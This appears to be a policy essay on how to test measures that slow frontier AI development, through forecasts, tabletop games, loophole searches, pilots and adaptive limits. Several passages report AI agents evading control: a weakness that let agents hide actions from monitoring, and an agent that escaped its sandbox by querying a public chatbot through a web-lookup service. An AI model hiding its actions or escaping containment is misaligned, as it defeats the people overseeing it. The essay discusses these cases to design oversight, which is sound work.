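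The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to test experts before relying on them. The organiser mixes in questions whose answers the organiser knows but the experts don't, and gives more weight to experts whose estimated ranges contain the truth about as often as they should. For a pacing measure, these questions could come from companies' private records, such as how much compute a team used last month. Someone who estimates such things well may still be poor at predicting how a government or a rival will react.

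### Rehearsing the measure

In a tabletop exercise, people play the heads of companies and governments while a moderator describes events and decides what their actions lead to. It can reveal reactions that nobody would put into a simulation, because the players surprise one another. Officials may discover that two agencies each expected the other to enforce the rule, or that a company's lawyers would take a week to answer a request that planners had expected to take an hour.

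The best-documented exercise on AI races is probably Intelligence Rising, in which players lead countries and AI companies through several years of development. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described patterns from 43 games run over four years. Races between players were destabilising, and players often reached international agreements that then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered greatly, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These patterns are the impressions of people who ran the games, and the rules shaped what players could do, so the findings are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it would happen.

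The AI Futures Project runs its own exercise for groups that request it. To test a pacing measure, an organiser could give players a draft of the minimum compute shares and see what they do with spare chips, whom they try to hire and whether a rival government matches the restriction. Former officials and executives are useful players because they know what their old organisations would resist. Current officials and executives may not reveal plans they intend to use.

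The organiser of a game can run it with and without the rule and choose at random who plays which version, which provides the control group that a real measure lacks. But a small number of games gives an imprecise result. If a race breaks out in 16 of 20 games without the rule and in 10 of 20 with it, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28 points. Even a clear difference would apply only to the game. If the moderator decides that a rival catches up in a year, the players can't discover that it would really take six months.

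Organisers could run thousands of games with AI models as players. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly in particular actions. AI players are therefore useful for finding situations worth trying with people, but using them to predict what a real government would do is much harder to justify.

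A written scenario takes fewer resources than a game. In a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discusses "scenario scrutiny", which means telling a detailed story of what happens after a policy takes effect and looking for where it breaks down. Writing out each month makes it harder to skip an awkward step, such as replacing an auditor who resigns. But the writer chooses what happens, and a vivid story can seem more probable than it is.

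A measure has to work in several possible futures, so testing it against one scenario isn't enough. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes five, ranging from a new AI winter, when progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion, and recommends testing policies against a range of them. In a winter, a nine-month lag would do little and might burden companies needlessly. In an explosion, the lag would have its largest effect but also face the strongest pressure to break it. If a measure fails in one of the futures, the government can decide in advance what would make it change or drop the rule.

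### Paying people to break the rule

An organiser who mainly wants to find loopholes should ask testers to look for them directly, because players in a tabletop exercise have many other things to think about. Testers receive the draft rule and a description of a fictional company, including its chips, staff, contracts and accounts. They try to speed up the company's research as much as possible without breaking the rule's wording. Lawyers then close the loopholes and give the testers the new text. Former employees of AI companies and tax lawyers would make good testers, and a bounty for each new loophole would give them a reason to keep looking.

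AI agents can search draft rules for loopholes on a much larger scale than people can. In 2022, tax researchers proposed a similar system, Shelter Check, to search draft tax laws for avoidance schemes. To test a pacing rule, an organiser could put agents in charge of a simulated company subject to the rule and reward them for research progress. The simulation would need strict isolation from real computers, because agents can find routes their developers hadn't planned for, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. An agent might also exploit a fault in the simulation that no real company has, so people would have to check each result.

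Two teams searching independently can estimate how many loopholes they have both missed. Suppose one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all loopholes. Its 15 are then about half of the total, which is about 30. The teams have found 25 different loopholes between them, so about five remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals. It underestimates the number left if some loopholes are hard for everyone to find, so the teams should differ as much as possible, for instance with lawyers in one and research engineers in the other.

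A loophole search is the best of these methods for finding substitution. It can't show whether companies would use a loophole, because using one may cost more than it gains or embarrass the company. It also doesn't measure how much delay would be lost unless someone simulates the loophole. The organiser should keep the list private until the lawyers have finished, because it could help companies evade the measure.

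### Testing the methods on the past

Anyone can check the record of forecasting models. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated when developers would have enough compute to build AI as capable as people. Cotra correctly expected growing compute to drive progress, but put the arrival of such AI in the 2050s, which now looks about 20 years too late. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that compute and algorithms had improved faster than Davidson expected, and that newer data bring his model's median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

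The structure of these models was therefore better than the numbers in them, and checking each part separately is more useful than checking only the final date. Outside readers can help with this, as when one found mistakes in the AI Futures Project's earlier model. Correcting the main mistake would have made the median date for AI that outperforms human coders about nine months later.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when someone checks it. In April, Kokotajlo wrote that events had been moving about 65 per cent as fast as in AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario. After METR's report in the autumn, thezvi judged AI research to be several months ahead of that scenario.

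All these checks concern the baseline. A model could predict AI progress perfectly and still be wrong about how companies respond to a rule. Researchers can test its predictions of those responses by running it on an earlier restriction whose outcome is known. For the 2001 limits on federal funding for stem-cell research, they would give the modellers only information available that summer, such as which laboratories depended on federal money and how much private money was available. The modellers would forecast American stem-cell research output for each year, and the researchers would compare the forecasts with the dip and recovery that Furman and colleagues found.

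This test is demanding because simple models fail it in opposite ways. A model without displacement would predict a shortfall that lasted as long as the limits did, until 2009, while a model in which private money replaced federal money at once would predict almost no shortfall. To pass, a model has to get both the speed and the final size of the response right. The speed also matters most for a pacing measure that might last only a year.

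Researchers could test the other methods on past cases too:

- For a harm map, they could give people the text of the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research and see whether they list the disruption to seasonal flu work. They should also count the harms on the list that never happened, or the longest list would always win.
- For a loophole search, testers could start with the original American rules on chip exports and try to discover that Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad.
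- For expert forecasts, the organiser could ask about little-known restrictions, since the experts will remember the famous ones.

Tabletop exercises are harder to score. Admiral Chester Nimitz wrote after the Second World War that games at the US Naval War College had anticipated everything in the Pacific except the kamikaze attacks. But officers had played the war so many times and in so many ways that they had also rehearsed many events that never happened. An exercise would be more credible as a forecast if its players wrote down, before the event, which outcome they thought most likely.

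Hindsight weakens all of these tests. Modellers who know that stem-cell research recovered will tend to include whatever made it recover, even if they try not to. They can reduce this problem by adjusting a model on one case and testing it on another they haven't studied. An AI model trained only on text from before 2001 could also make forecasts without knowing the outcome. But few restrictions on research have been measured well, and none covered companies whose products could do the research themselves. Failing on the stem-cell case would be a reason to trust a model less on AI, but passing would be only weak evidence that its AI forecasts are reliable.

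| Method | Displacement | Rebound | Substitution | Backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm map or pre-mortem | Suggests where work might go | Suggests what might pile up | Suggests some routes | Traces how harm could arise, but not how likely it is |
| AI Futures Model | Only if modellers add the developers outside the rule | Estimates its speed, if the guesses about chips are right | Covers AI labour in place of compute, but not new research methods | Can show dangerous AI arriving sooner, but not all the causes |
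| Model of customers' choices, such as RAND's | Covers users who move to services nobody monitors | Little use | Covers changes in what users buy | Can show when higher costs spread AI further |
| Conditional forecasts and expert elicitation | Can give a number, which also reflects why the rule passed | Weak on size and timing | Good for narrow questions to people who do the work | Can mistake the cause of a rule for its effect |
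| Tabletop exercise or scenario | Shows whom players hire and where they invest | Weak, because the moderator sets the speed | Finds some routes | Best for reactions by rivals and governments |
| Loophole search | Finds routes through suppliers and partners | Finds ways to stockpile | Best method, though it doesn't show how much delay is lost | Only if testers also look for dangerous loopholes |
| Test on a past restriction | Checks predicted size and speed | Few suitable cases | Checks whether the method finds known routes | Few clear cases |

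## Pilots, staged introduction and the decision to go ahead

Evaluators who rely on models and exercises have to guess how real companies would behave under a rule. In a pilot, they can observe some of this behaviour directly. The organisers apply a mild version of the measure for a limited time, having decided beforehand which results would lead them to extend, change or drop it.

### A trial of the safety minimum

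The AI Futures Project wants the government and the companies to pilot all its proposals, and expects the most direct benefit from a minimum share of compute for safety research, roughly 5 to 20 per cent. Its members all favour piloting a moderate measure immediately so that officials and auditors gain experience. Companies could appeal to auditors to keep particular details of the published safety work secret. The group does not specify how a trial should be designed.

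What a pilot can test depends heavily on the minimum share of compute it requires for safety research. Anthropic appears to give safety research about 4 per cent of its compute, so a 5 per cent minimum would hardly affect it, while 20 per cent would require a fivefold increase. A pilot at 5 per cent would therefore test only how the rule is administered, but at 20 per cent it would begin to test its effects.

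Suppose the four largest US developers take part for a year and move up to 20 per cent in an order drawn by lot. The first starts at 20 and the others at 5, and another moves up every two months, so even the last spends six months at the higher level. Companies still waiting to move up serve as the comparison. The four companies can be ordered in 24 ways, so results that match the order perfectly would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing so by luck, or about 4 per cent. Anything less than a perfect match would miss the usual 5 per cent standard of statistical evidence.

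Comparing projects within a company can give much stronger evidence than comparing companies, because a company has far more projects than the industry has companies. The AI Futures Project suggests an alternative to publication, in which auditors confirm that the compute was used for safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights. The organisers could randomly assign half the projects to publication and half to auditing. They would then learn whether publication deters capability work more than it harms the safety research.

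| Question | What to measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Did safety research get the compute? | Chip-hours, with random checks of projects | Records from before anyone proposed the pilot |
| Did models become safer? | Share of planted misbehaviour that safeguards miss | The same safeguards, frozen at the start |
| Did the work raise capabilities? | Gain when a separate team applies the results to the company's best model | A capability project of the same size |
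| Did publication distort the research? | Share of experiments that use the company's real training code | Projects under the confidential rule |
| Did capability work move elsewhere? | Departures, chip leases and outside research contracts | Earlier records |
| What did enforcement cost? | Auditors' hours, monitoring compute and time taken by appeals | The planned budget |

Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly how long each company needs at one level. In the model, a regulator needs to know whether safety research is as productive as the fitted value or only 0.57 times as productive. Suppose safeguards miss 20 per cent of planted misbehaviour at the start, and the miss rate falls in proportion to the hazard. After three months at the usual research share, they would miss 15.4 per cent at the higher productivity and 17.2 per cent at the lower, and testers would need about 3,300 planted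 attempts to tell these rates apart reliably. After six months the rates would be 11.9 and 14.9 per cent, and about 1,100 attempts would be enough. The attempts have to differ, since a thousand versions of one trick provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

Auditors would need the same access as employees, and a common fund should pay them, so that no company can punish them for an unwelcome finding by cancelling their contract. The testers who plant misbehaviour should work separately and keep the list of what they planted from the company.

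The organisers should also write the stopping rule in advance. They could stop raising the minimum if more than a fifth of the safety compute advanced capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes a spillover of a fifth, which is enough to make Gan's monthly ceiling raise the risk. The organisers could stop the publication rule at once if a published result helped attackers. But they should judge the safety results only on dates fixed beforehand. If a measure has no effect, someone who checks the results five times and stops at the first that passes the 5 per cent standard will wrongly find one about 14 per cent of the time.

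### What a short trial misses

This pilot would be a good test of auditing and the value of safety research, but it could hardly measure a slowdown. Dean and Larsen's example company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research. If it raised its safety share from 4 to 20 per cent by taking compute only from that research, its capability compute would fall by a quarter. Under Gan's square-root assumption, research would slow by about 13 per cent. Over six months, the company would lose about three and a half weeks of progress, or roughly one point on Epoch AI's index, which is too little to detect.

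The companies also affect one another, so if the first to reach 20 per cent loses researchers to the others, the comparison will overstate the slowdown. If only volunteers take part, they will probably be the companies that already care most about safety. The results might decide whether Congress makes the rule permanent, so a company that dislikes the rule has a reason to make the pilot go badly.

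A pilot that finds no displacement is weak evidence that a permanent rule would cause none. Displacement takes time and money, and few people would move a laboratory to avoid a limit that will soon end. A six-month pilot of the 2001 stem-cell funding limits would have found the fall in American research but not the recovery, which took years.

A short pilot can just as easily miss rebound. If a company's compute doubles every six months, it grows by about 19 per cent during a six-week limit but quadruples during a year-long one. Even if the company used all the added compute for research after the six-week limit, its research would speed up by only about 9 per cent.

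### Rehearsing enforcement

An enforcement dry run tests the auditing without restricting anyone. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests setting up checks on how much compute serves outside customers before requiring any minimum. Officials could also use the dry run to choose auditors, negotiate their access, and find out which checks AI can do. Operators can erase an AI auditor's memory afterwards, which should reassure a company worried about its secrets. The Institute for Progress proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, with test facilities and eventually an entire data centre where outsiders could verify how the chips are used.

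The most useful dry run would include planted violations, to measure how often reviewers recognise the mislabelled work that Dean and Larsen's random checks are meant to catch. A company's own engineers could disguise 30 capability projects as safety work and mix them with genuine safety projects. If the reviewers caught 24, the estimated detection rate would be 80 per cent, with an uncertainty range of about 61 to 92 per cent. The organisers should also count how many genuine safety projects the reviewers wrongly flagged, since reviewers could catch every disguised project by flagging all the projects they saw.

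Outside reviewers have already done something similar at OpenAI. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A dry run for a pacing measure should include a second visit to check repairs, because auditors can't enforce the measure without confirming that problems have been fixed.

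A dry run can also reveal problems with a rule's definitions. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the work being monitored. If a company monitored inference that took up 30 per cent of its chips, the monitoring would use 6 per cent of its total compute. If the rule counted monitoring as safety work, the company could then meet a requirement to devote 5 per cent of its compute to safety without doing any new research.

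Dry runs are limited as tests because companies have nothing to gain by cheating in them and control what the auditors see. Zvi complains that Anthropic and OpenAI, to protect their intellectual property, have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another for its own use. A dry run might therefore show only that auditors can check a company that wants them to succeed. Paying a team inside the company to hide violations would make the test harder, but the team would still not tell the lies that a company under real pressure might tell.

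### Three unplanned trials

Events in 2026 have already tested parts of a pacing measure, although nobody designed them for that purpose.

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it barred its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using internet tools, then reviewed the affected jobs one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold, although smaller runs continued. On 20 September, an agent under test sent questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up web addresses. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI then stopped all inference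 for its most capable models. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop dangerous work quickly and restart it job by job. They also show that a pause doesn't automatically make the work safe, since the September escape came about a month after OpenAI announced its improvements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first, which suggests that the restrictions had held up that work too. A government planning a pause could follow the same sequence.

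The pauses give almost no evidence about delay or displacement. Two weeks of progress is about half a point on Epoch's index, and much of the research continued anyway. OpenAI disclosed the summer pause in mid-August, after it had ended, so rivals had little chance to respond. The company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research is closer to a deliberate experiment. The wait is meant to keep the loop in which models help build their successors from speeding up without human supervision. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares this purpose to that of a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Amodei has also proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

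The experiment could show whether 14 days is long enough to study a model if Anthropic recorded the day on which its safety researchers found each serious fault. If they found nearly all the faults in the first week, extending the wait to 90 days would reveal little more, but if they were still finding faults on day 14, the wait would be too short. The company could also randomly give half its capability teams the new model after 14 days and the rest after 28. Comparing their progress would help to show how much a new model speeds up research, though it would understate the effect because teams share code.

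The wait can't show how competitors would react to a binding rule, and the delay it causes is too small to detect. Anthropic also decides when a model is finished and whether it advances the frontier, so the company could make the wait look more or less burdensome than a legally required one would be.

The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls showed that officials can force a company to halt a model's release within hours. It also showed that an order aimed at foreign users can affect everyone if nobody has tested whether the company can tell foreign users from other users. A dry run would have revealed that problem.

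The suspension was also a rare chance to measure customer displacement, since rivals' records would show where Anthropic's customers went. But it provides very little evidence about AI development, and it may even have sped up Anthropic's next model if the company moved the idle chips to research.

### Criteria and capacity

The Institute for Progress offers five criteria for choosing early measures. A government should:

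- restrict only the development work that could cause serious harm that nobody can undo;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
- choose measures that are cheap, or useful for other reasons, in case the dangers never appear;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating powers that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to favour a few companies.

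The export-control suspension does badly on these criteria because it cut customers off from existing AI and relied on a power that officials used without a specific explanation. The safety minimum does better because most safety research would be useful even if AI progressed slowly, and the same share would apply to every large US developer. It does less well on the first criterion, since it would take compute from harmless as well as dangerous research. It would also put American companies at some disadvantage to foreign ones, depending on how high the minimum was.

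The criteria screen well for harmful side effects, but none of them tests whether the measure works, so a rule that delayed nothing could pass all five. An evaluator would have to add a criterion requiring a minimum useful delay, or some other benefit, and say how long the measure should take to produce it.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate before they decide what to regulate. They favour reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, model testing, better security and expert staff, all of which burden companies very little. They support almost unlimited spending on these preparations, because even a small chance of handling such an important technology better would justify the money. Governments need to start early because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

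Winter and Bullock argue against early restrictions on the grounds that governments predict technology badly. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping, but personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its strongest reasoning system. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, the state would have needed a new law to correct the threshold. Congress is even slower, and only 27 bills became federal law in 2023. Winter and Bullock therefore prefer definitions that an agency can update and rules that take effect only after a specified event.

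Winter and Bullock accept that a government with more power to act may find reasons to use it, and they propose oversight by elected politicians as a safeguard. They also leave wider emergency powers off their list because a government could use them against its opponents.

The approach has two weaknesses as a way of preparing for pacing. First, the capacity it builds can disappear. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required only an email every few months from each of about five companies, and the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Second, an agency that has only collected information still doesn't know how companies respond to a limit. The AI Futures Project adds that a government which plans to wait for the Automated Coder milestone may change its mind, or may not agree that AI has reached the milestone until it has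 passed more dangerous ones.

### The burden of proof

People who want evidence before a government slows AI can point out that a failed measure may be irreversible. A country that loses its lead might not regain it, and officials rarely abolish an agency once it exists. Winter and Bullock mention nuclear power, where heavy regulation may have caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by leaving people to breathe the pollution from other fuels. In Gan's model, even a sensible-looking limit raises the chance of catastrophe if safety research is weak. Drug regulators require evidence that a new drug works because plausible treatments often fail, and a pacing measure would affect everyone, including people who might die waiting for cures that faster AI would have found. A badly designed rule could also discredit better ones. On this view, people who propose restricting useful work should first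 show that the restriction helps.

The opposing argument is that going ahead at full speed is also an untested policy. No company has automated all its AI research, and nobody has shown that doing so is safe. Some evidence about a pacing measure can come only from adopting it, so a measure that had to be proven in advance would never be adopted. Losing control of AI would also be harder to reverse than any law. Amodei describes this period as the most treacherous stretch of the journey and thinks companies need to slow down enough to navigate it. Waiting for certainty could also lead to a cruder measure, passed in a hurry after a disaster with no time to test it.

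Neither side can win by claiming that its preferred course is the neutral one. The right standard of evidence depends on the stakes. If a measure that works brings a benefit G and one that backfires does harm H, adopting it is worthwhile when

chance that it works > H ÷ (G + H)

If a good measure would do as much good (G) as a bad one would do harm (H), then more than 50 per cent confidence that the measure is good is enough to go ahead. Someone who asks for 95 per cent confidence is assuming that a bad measure does 19 times as much harm as a good one does good. That may be reasonable for a permanent worldwide ban, but it is a strange standard for a 5 per cent safety minimum that ends after a year.

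Whether to run a pilot first is a separate question, because the pilot uses up time. Suppose a measure has a 60 per cent chance of working, which is worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance of backfiring, which costs 10. Adopting it now is worth 2 on average. Suppose also that waiting for a pilot reduces both the benefit and the harm by 30 per cent. If the pilot gives the right verdict with probability a, and the government follows it, the value is

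7 × [0.6a − 0.4(1 − a)] = 7 × (a − 0.4)

A perfect pilot would be worth 4.2, more than twice as much as acting at once, but a pilot has to be right at least 69 per cent of the time to justify the wait. That accuracy is easy to reach on a question such as whether auditors can count compute, and much harder on whether a rival country would catch up. A government should therefore pilot the parts that a short trial can settle, and decide the rest using the models, past cases and judgement it already has.

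### A limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, propose a way to act while learning. In their model, people learn about a new technology when a company scales it up and when they wait for side effects to appear. Scaling up is risky because the company can't reverse it, while waiting is safer but delays the benefits.

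Suppose a new level of AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it brings society a benefit of 10 a year for ten years. Otherwise it does irreversible damage of 300. Going ahead now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20. If a year of waiting would reveal whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90, or 72. A company that gets the full benefit but suffers only a tenth of the damage values going ahead now at 74 and waiting at 72, so it goes ahead.

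The regulator's answer is an adaptive speed limit. At each date t, it works out the level L(t) that it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given everything it knows, and then applies a simple rule:

company's level at date t ≤ L(t)

The company may go more slowly than the limit but not faster. The limit rises after good news and may stay the same after bad news, but it never falls, because in the model nobody can undo a step. In the example, the limit holds the company back for a year and then lifts if the technology proves safe. This develops an earlier idea from Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2025), in which a company could expand freely within a "sandbox" whose boundary moved with new information.

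Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result than the limit when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how much its incentives favor risk. The company is always more willing to take risks than the regulator, so if it chooses to stay below the limit, it has probably learned something worrying. The regulator benefits from what the company knows without having to ask.

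Among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never want to abandon later, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. Economists call this property time-consistency. A regulator that threatened a penalty it would later prefer to waive would give companies a reason to test the threat. The result also holds when waiting gives time to repair a dangerous technology, which safety research might do.

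The model contains only one company, which seriously limits its use for pacing. In a race, one company may stay below the limit because it has run out of money, and another may gain from the first one's caution. The regulator also has to measure the company's level accurately and needs good information to choose a good limit. Winter and Bullock's preparations have a practical use because they would make the agency better informed. The capability checkpoints that Amodei favours, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, are similar in form to such a limit.

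A government could apply the same principle to the pacing measure itself and tighten it only as evidence about side effects arrives. The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Stage | What companies must do | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Open their compute records, with no limit | Auditors catch at least four in five planted violations |
| 5 per cent safety minimum | Publish the safety work | Spillover into capabilities stays below a fifth, and auditors settle appeals within days |
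| 20 per cent safety minimum | Give up some capability research | Safeguards miss clearly fewer planted attempts, and spending on outside research doesn't jump |
| 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety | Cut capability research to about 5 per cent | None from trials, so officials need a forecast of rivals' progress and a plan for ending the limit |

The jump to the last stage is the largest, and the earlier stages provide little evidence about it. A government could add steps in between, but each would take time, and the measure might arrive too late to matter. The process therefore needs a shortcut for emergencies, with the conditions for using it written in advance.

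### Reversal triggers and sunset clauses

A reversal trigger suspends or loosens a measure when a specified event occurs. A government might lift a limit if China came close to overtaking the United States. Such a trigger makes a measure easier to accept, but a carelessly designed one would go off by accident. Epoch AI has at times put the gap between American and Chinese models as low as four months, so a trigger set at five months would have gone off even with no pacing measure in place. The gap also narrows just before an American company releases a new model and widens again afterwards, so a trigger should require several readings in a row.

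Companies may also try to manipulate a trigger that lifts the limit when Chinese models come close to American ones. If officials measured the gap between public models, an American company that wanted the limit lifted could delay its best release until the Chinese models seemed close. A Chinese company that liked the limit could keep its own best model private. Testing unreleased models would solve the American half of the problem, but intelligence agencies would have to estimate how capable unreleased Chinese models are. Companies can also avoid a trigger that tightens a measure by keeping their test scores just below the threshold.

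To keep the rebound small, each trigger could loosen the limit by one step and start a review. But small steps might be too slow if the rival really was about to overtake, and a government that expected this would be tempted to ignore its own rule.

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This guards against regulation outlasting its purpose and forces officials to look at the evidence as the date approaches. But companies can prepare for that date, and the more certain they are that the limit will end, the more they gain by stockpiling chips, data and ideas. A fixed end date therefore probably increases rebound, though it reduces displacement.

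Companies can spend the whole period before the renewal vote lobbying to influence the result. If the measure has worked, voters may see no danger left to justify keeping it. Lawmakers can also renew a measure out of habit.

Ending a measure once a condition is met avoids setting an arbitrary date. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it had confirmed the repair and tested its system further. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has said it will extend its pretraining delay past January if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Each company decides for itself whether it has met its condition. Under a law, an agency would decide, and it might never be satisfied, because officials get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for benefits they delayed.

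A law could combine a condition with a final date, after which the limit loosens over several months. It could also let the limit expire but keep the reporting duties and auditors' access, so that officials could see any rebound and respond. Companies might object that permanent auditors make it too easy to bring the limit back. This is a real drawback for them, since investors would have to allow for a second slowdown, but without the auditors nobody outside the companies would know whether the measure had caused a lasting delay.
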